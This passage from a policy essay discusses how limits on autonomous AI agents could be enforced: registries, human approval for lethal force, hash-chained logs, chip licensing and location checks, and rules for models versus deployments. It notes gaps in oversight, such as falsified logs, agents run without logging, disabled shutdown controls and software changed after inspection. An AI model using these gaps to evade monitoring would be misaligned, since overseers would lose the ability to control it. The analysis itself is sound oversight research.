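*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes closer to a general limit. It calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious" before they are developed. Hardin (2026) lists faith groups, labour unions and conservative media figures among its supporters, which suggests the idea has broad appeal. But the declaration offers no test for whether controllability is obvious, and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about it.

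Other American bills would let companies use agents but aim to make those agents more trustworthy. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require them to serve their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill for national standards on finding, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks. Neither bill would stop a company from replacing a tool with an agent.

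Lawmakers have been more willing to require human involvement in the use of weapons. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports that a separate bill, the HALO Act, would give a human commander the final say and require detailed records of how the military chose its targets. Those records would make compliance easier to check than it would be under a rule that depends on the word "appropriate". They could show how long a commander had to decide and what information was on screen, but not how carefully the commander thought.

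### What inspectors would need

Inspectors first have to know that a system exists, which is one purpose of a registry. They then need access to the model, the code around it, its permissions and its logs, because an inspector who sees only one of these can miss the loop or the setting that removes human approval. Khanna's bill would put independent auditors inside every leading AI company and make it a crime for employees to disable logging or shutdown controls.

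The logs also have to be accurate and complete. China's guidelines suggest using blockchain and related methods to make agents' behaviour traceable. In a simple version, each log entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later alters an entry, the codes after it no longer match, and an inspector who kept a copy of the latest code will notice. This method can reveal changes to old entries, but not whether a company wrote a false entry originally or ran an agent without a log.

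*Keep the Future Human* relies heavily on computer chips for enforcement, since one company makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips and another manufactures most of them. Chips could require a regularly renewed licence to keep working. Their approximate location could also be verified. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within a millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometres from the sender.

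These methods suit a cap on computation much better than a limit on autonomy, because a chip does the same arithmetic whether its output goes to a reader or to a command line. By Aguirre's estimates, his cap on computation in use corresponds to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a single coding agent needs. Hardware controls would be more useful after inspectors had found a violation, because withdrawing the licence could then stop the system.

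Checking a rival country would be harder still. Aguirre wants an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. In BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but an army could show them a drone that asks for permission to fire, then change its software after they leave. Countries could more credibly agree to limit large computing centres, because these are difficult to hide, but they would have to rely on weaker evidence about how each side uses its models. Writing in October 2026, Bengio did not expect governments to regulate sufficiently in time.

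### Rules for models and rules for deployments

A limit can apply to a model or to a deployment, meaning a model together with its code, permissions and users. Rules for models are easier to enforce because only a few companies train the most capable ones. Inspectors can test a model before release by running it in a loop and seeing what it can do. The result may go out of date if someone invents a better way to run the model as an agent, and the test does little to predict whether a particular customer will use the model as an adviser or an agent.

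Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise a bill with a model rule, which would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban doesn't depend on autonomy, so a very capable tool would be as illegal as an agent. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that to enforce the ban, a new government department would get complete access to AI companies' digital and physical infrastructure, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

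Rules for deployments address the danger better than rules for models. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, argue that safety is at least as much a property of the whole system as of the model. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends authorising and monitoring each agent separately, even where many agents share a model. Under such rules, a hospital could use a powerful model for advice even if a regulator barred the same model from prescribing drugs by itself.

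Enforcement would be difficult because there are so many deployments. If 1,000 inspectors each checked one deployment a day for 200 days a year, they would need five years to check a million, and a user can change a deployment's permissions in seconds. Inspectors would have to concentrate on places where mistakes are serious and someone already holds a licence, such as banks, hospitals and power stations. There, they could check that a person really approves payments, prescriptions or changes to safety equipment.

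A private user who downloads a model and runs it in a loop at home would mostly escape such inspections. Only a rule that applies to models themselves can prevent this in advance, by stopping the developer from publishing the weights, but it would also stop everyone who wanted to run the same model as a tool.
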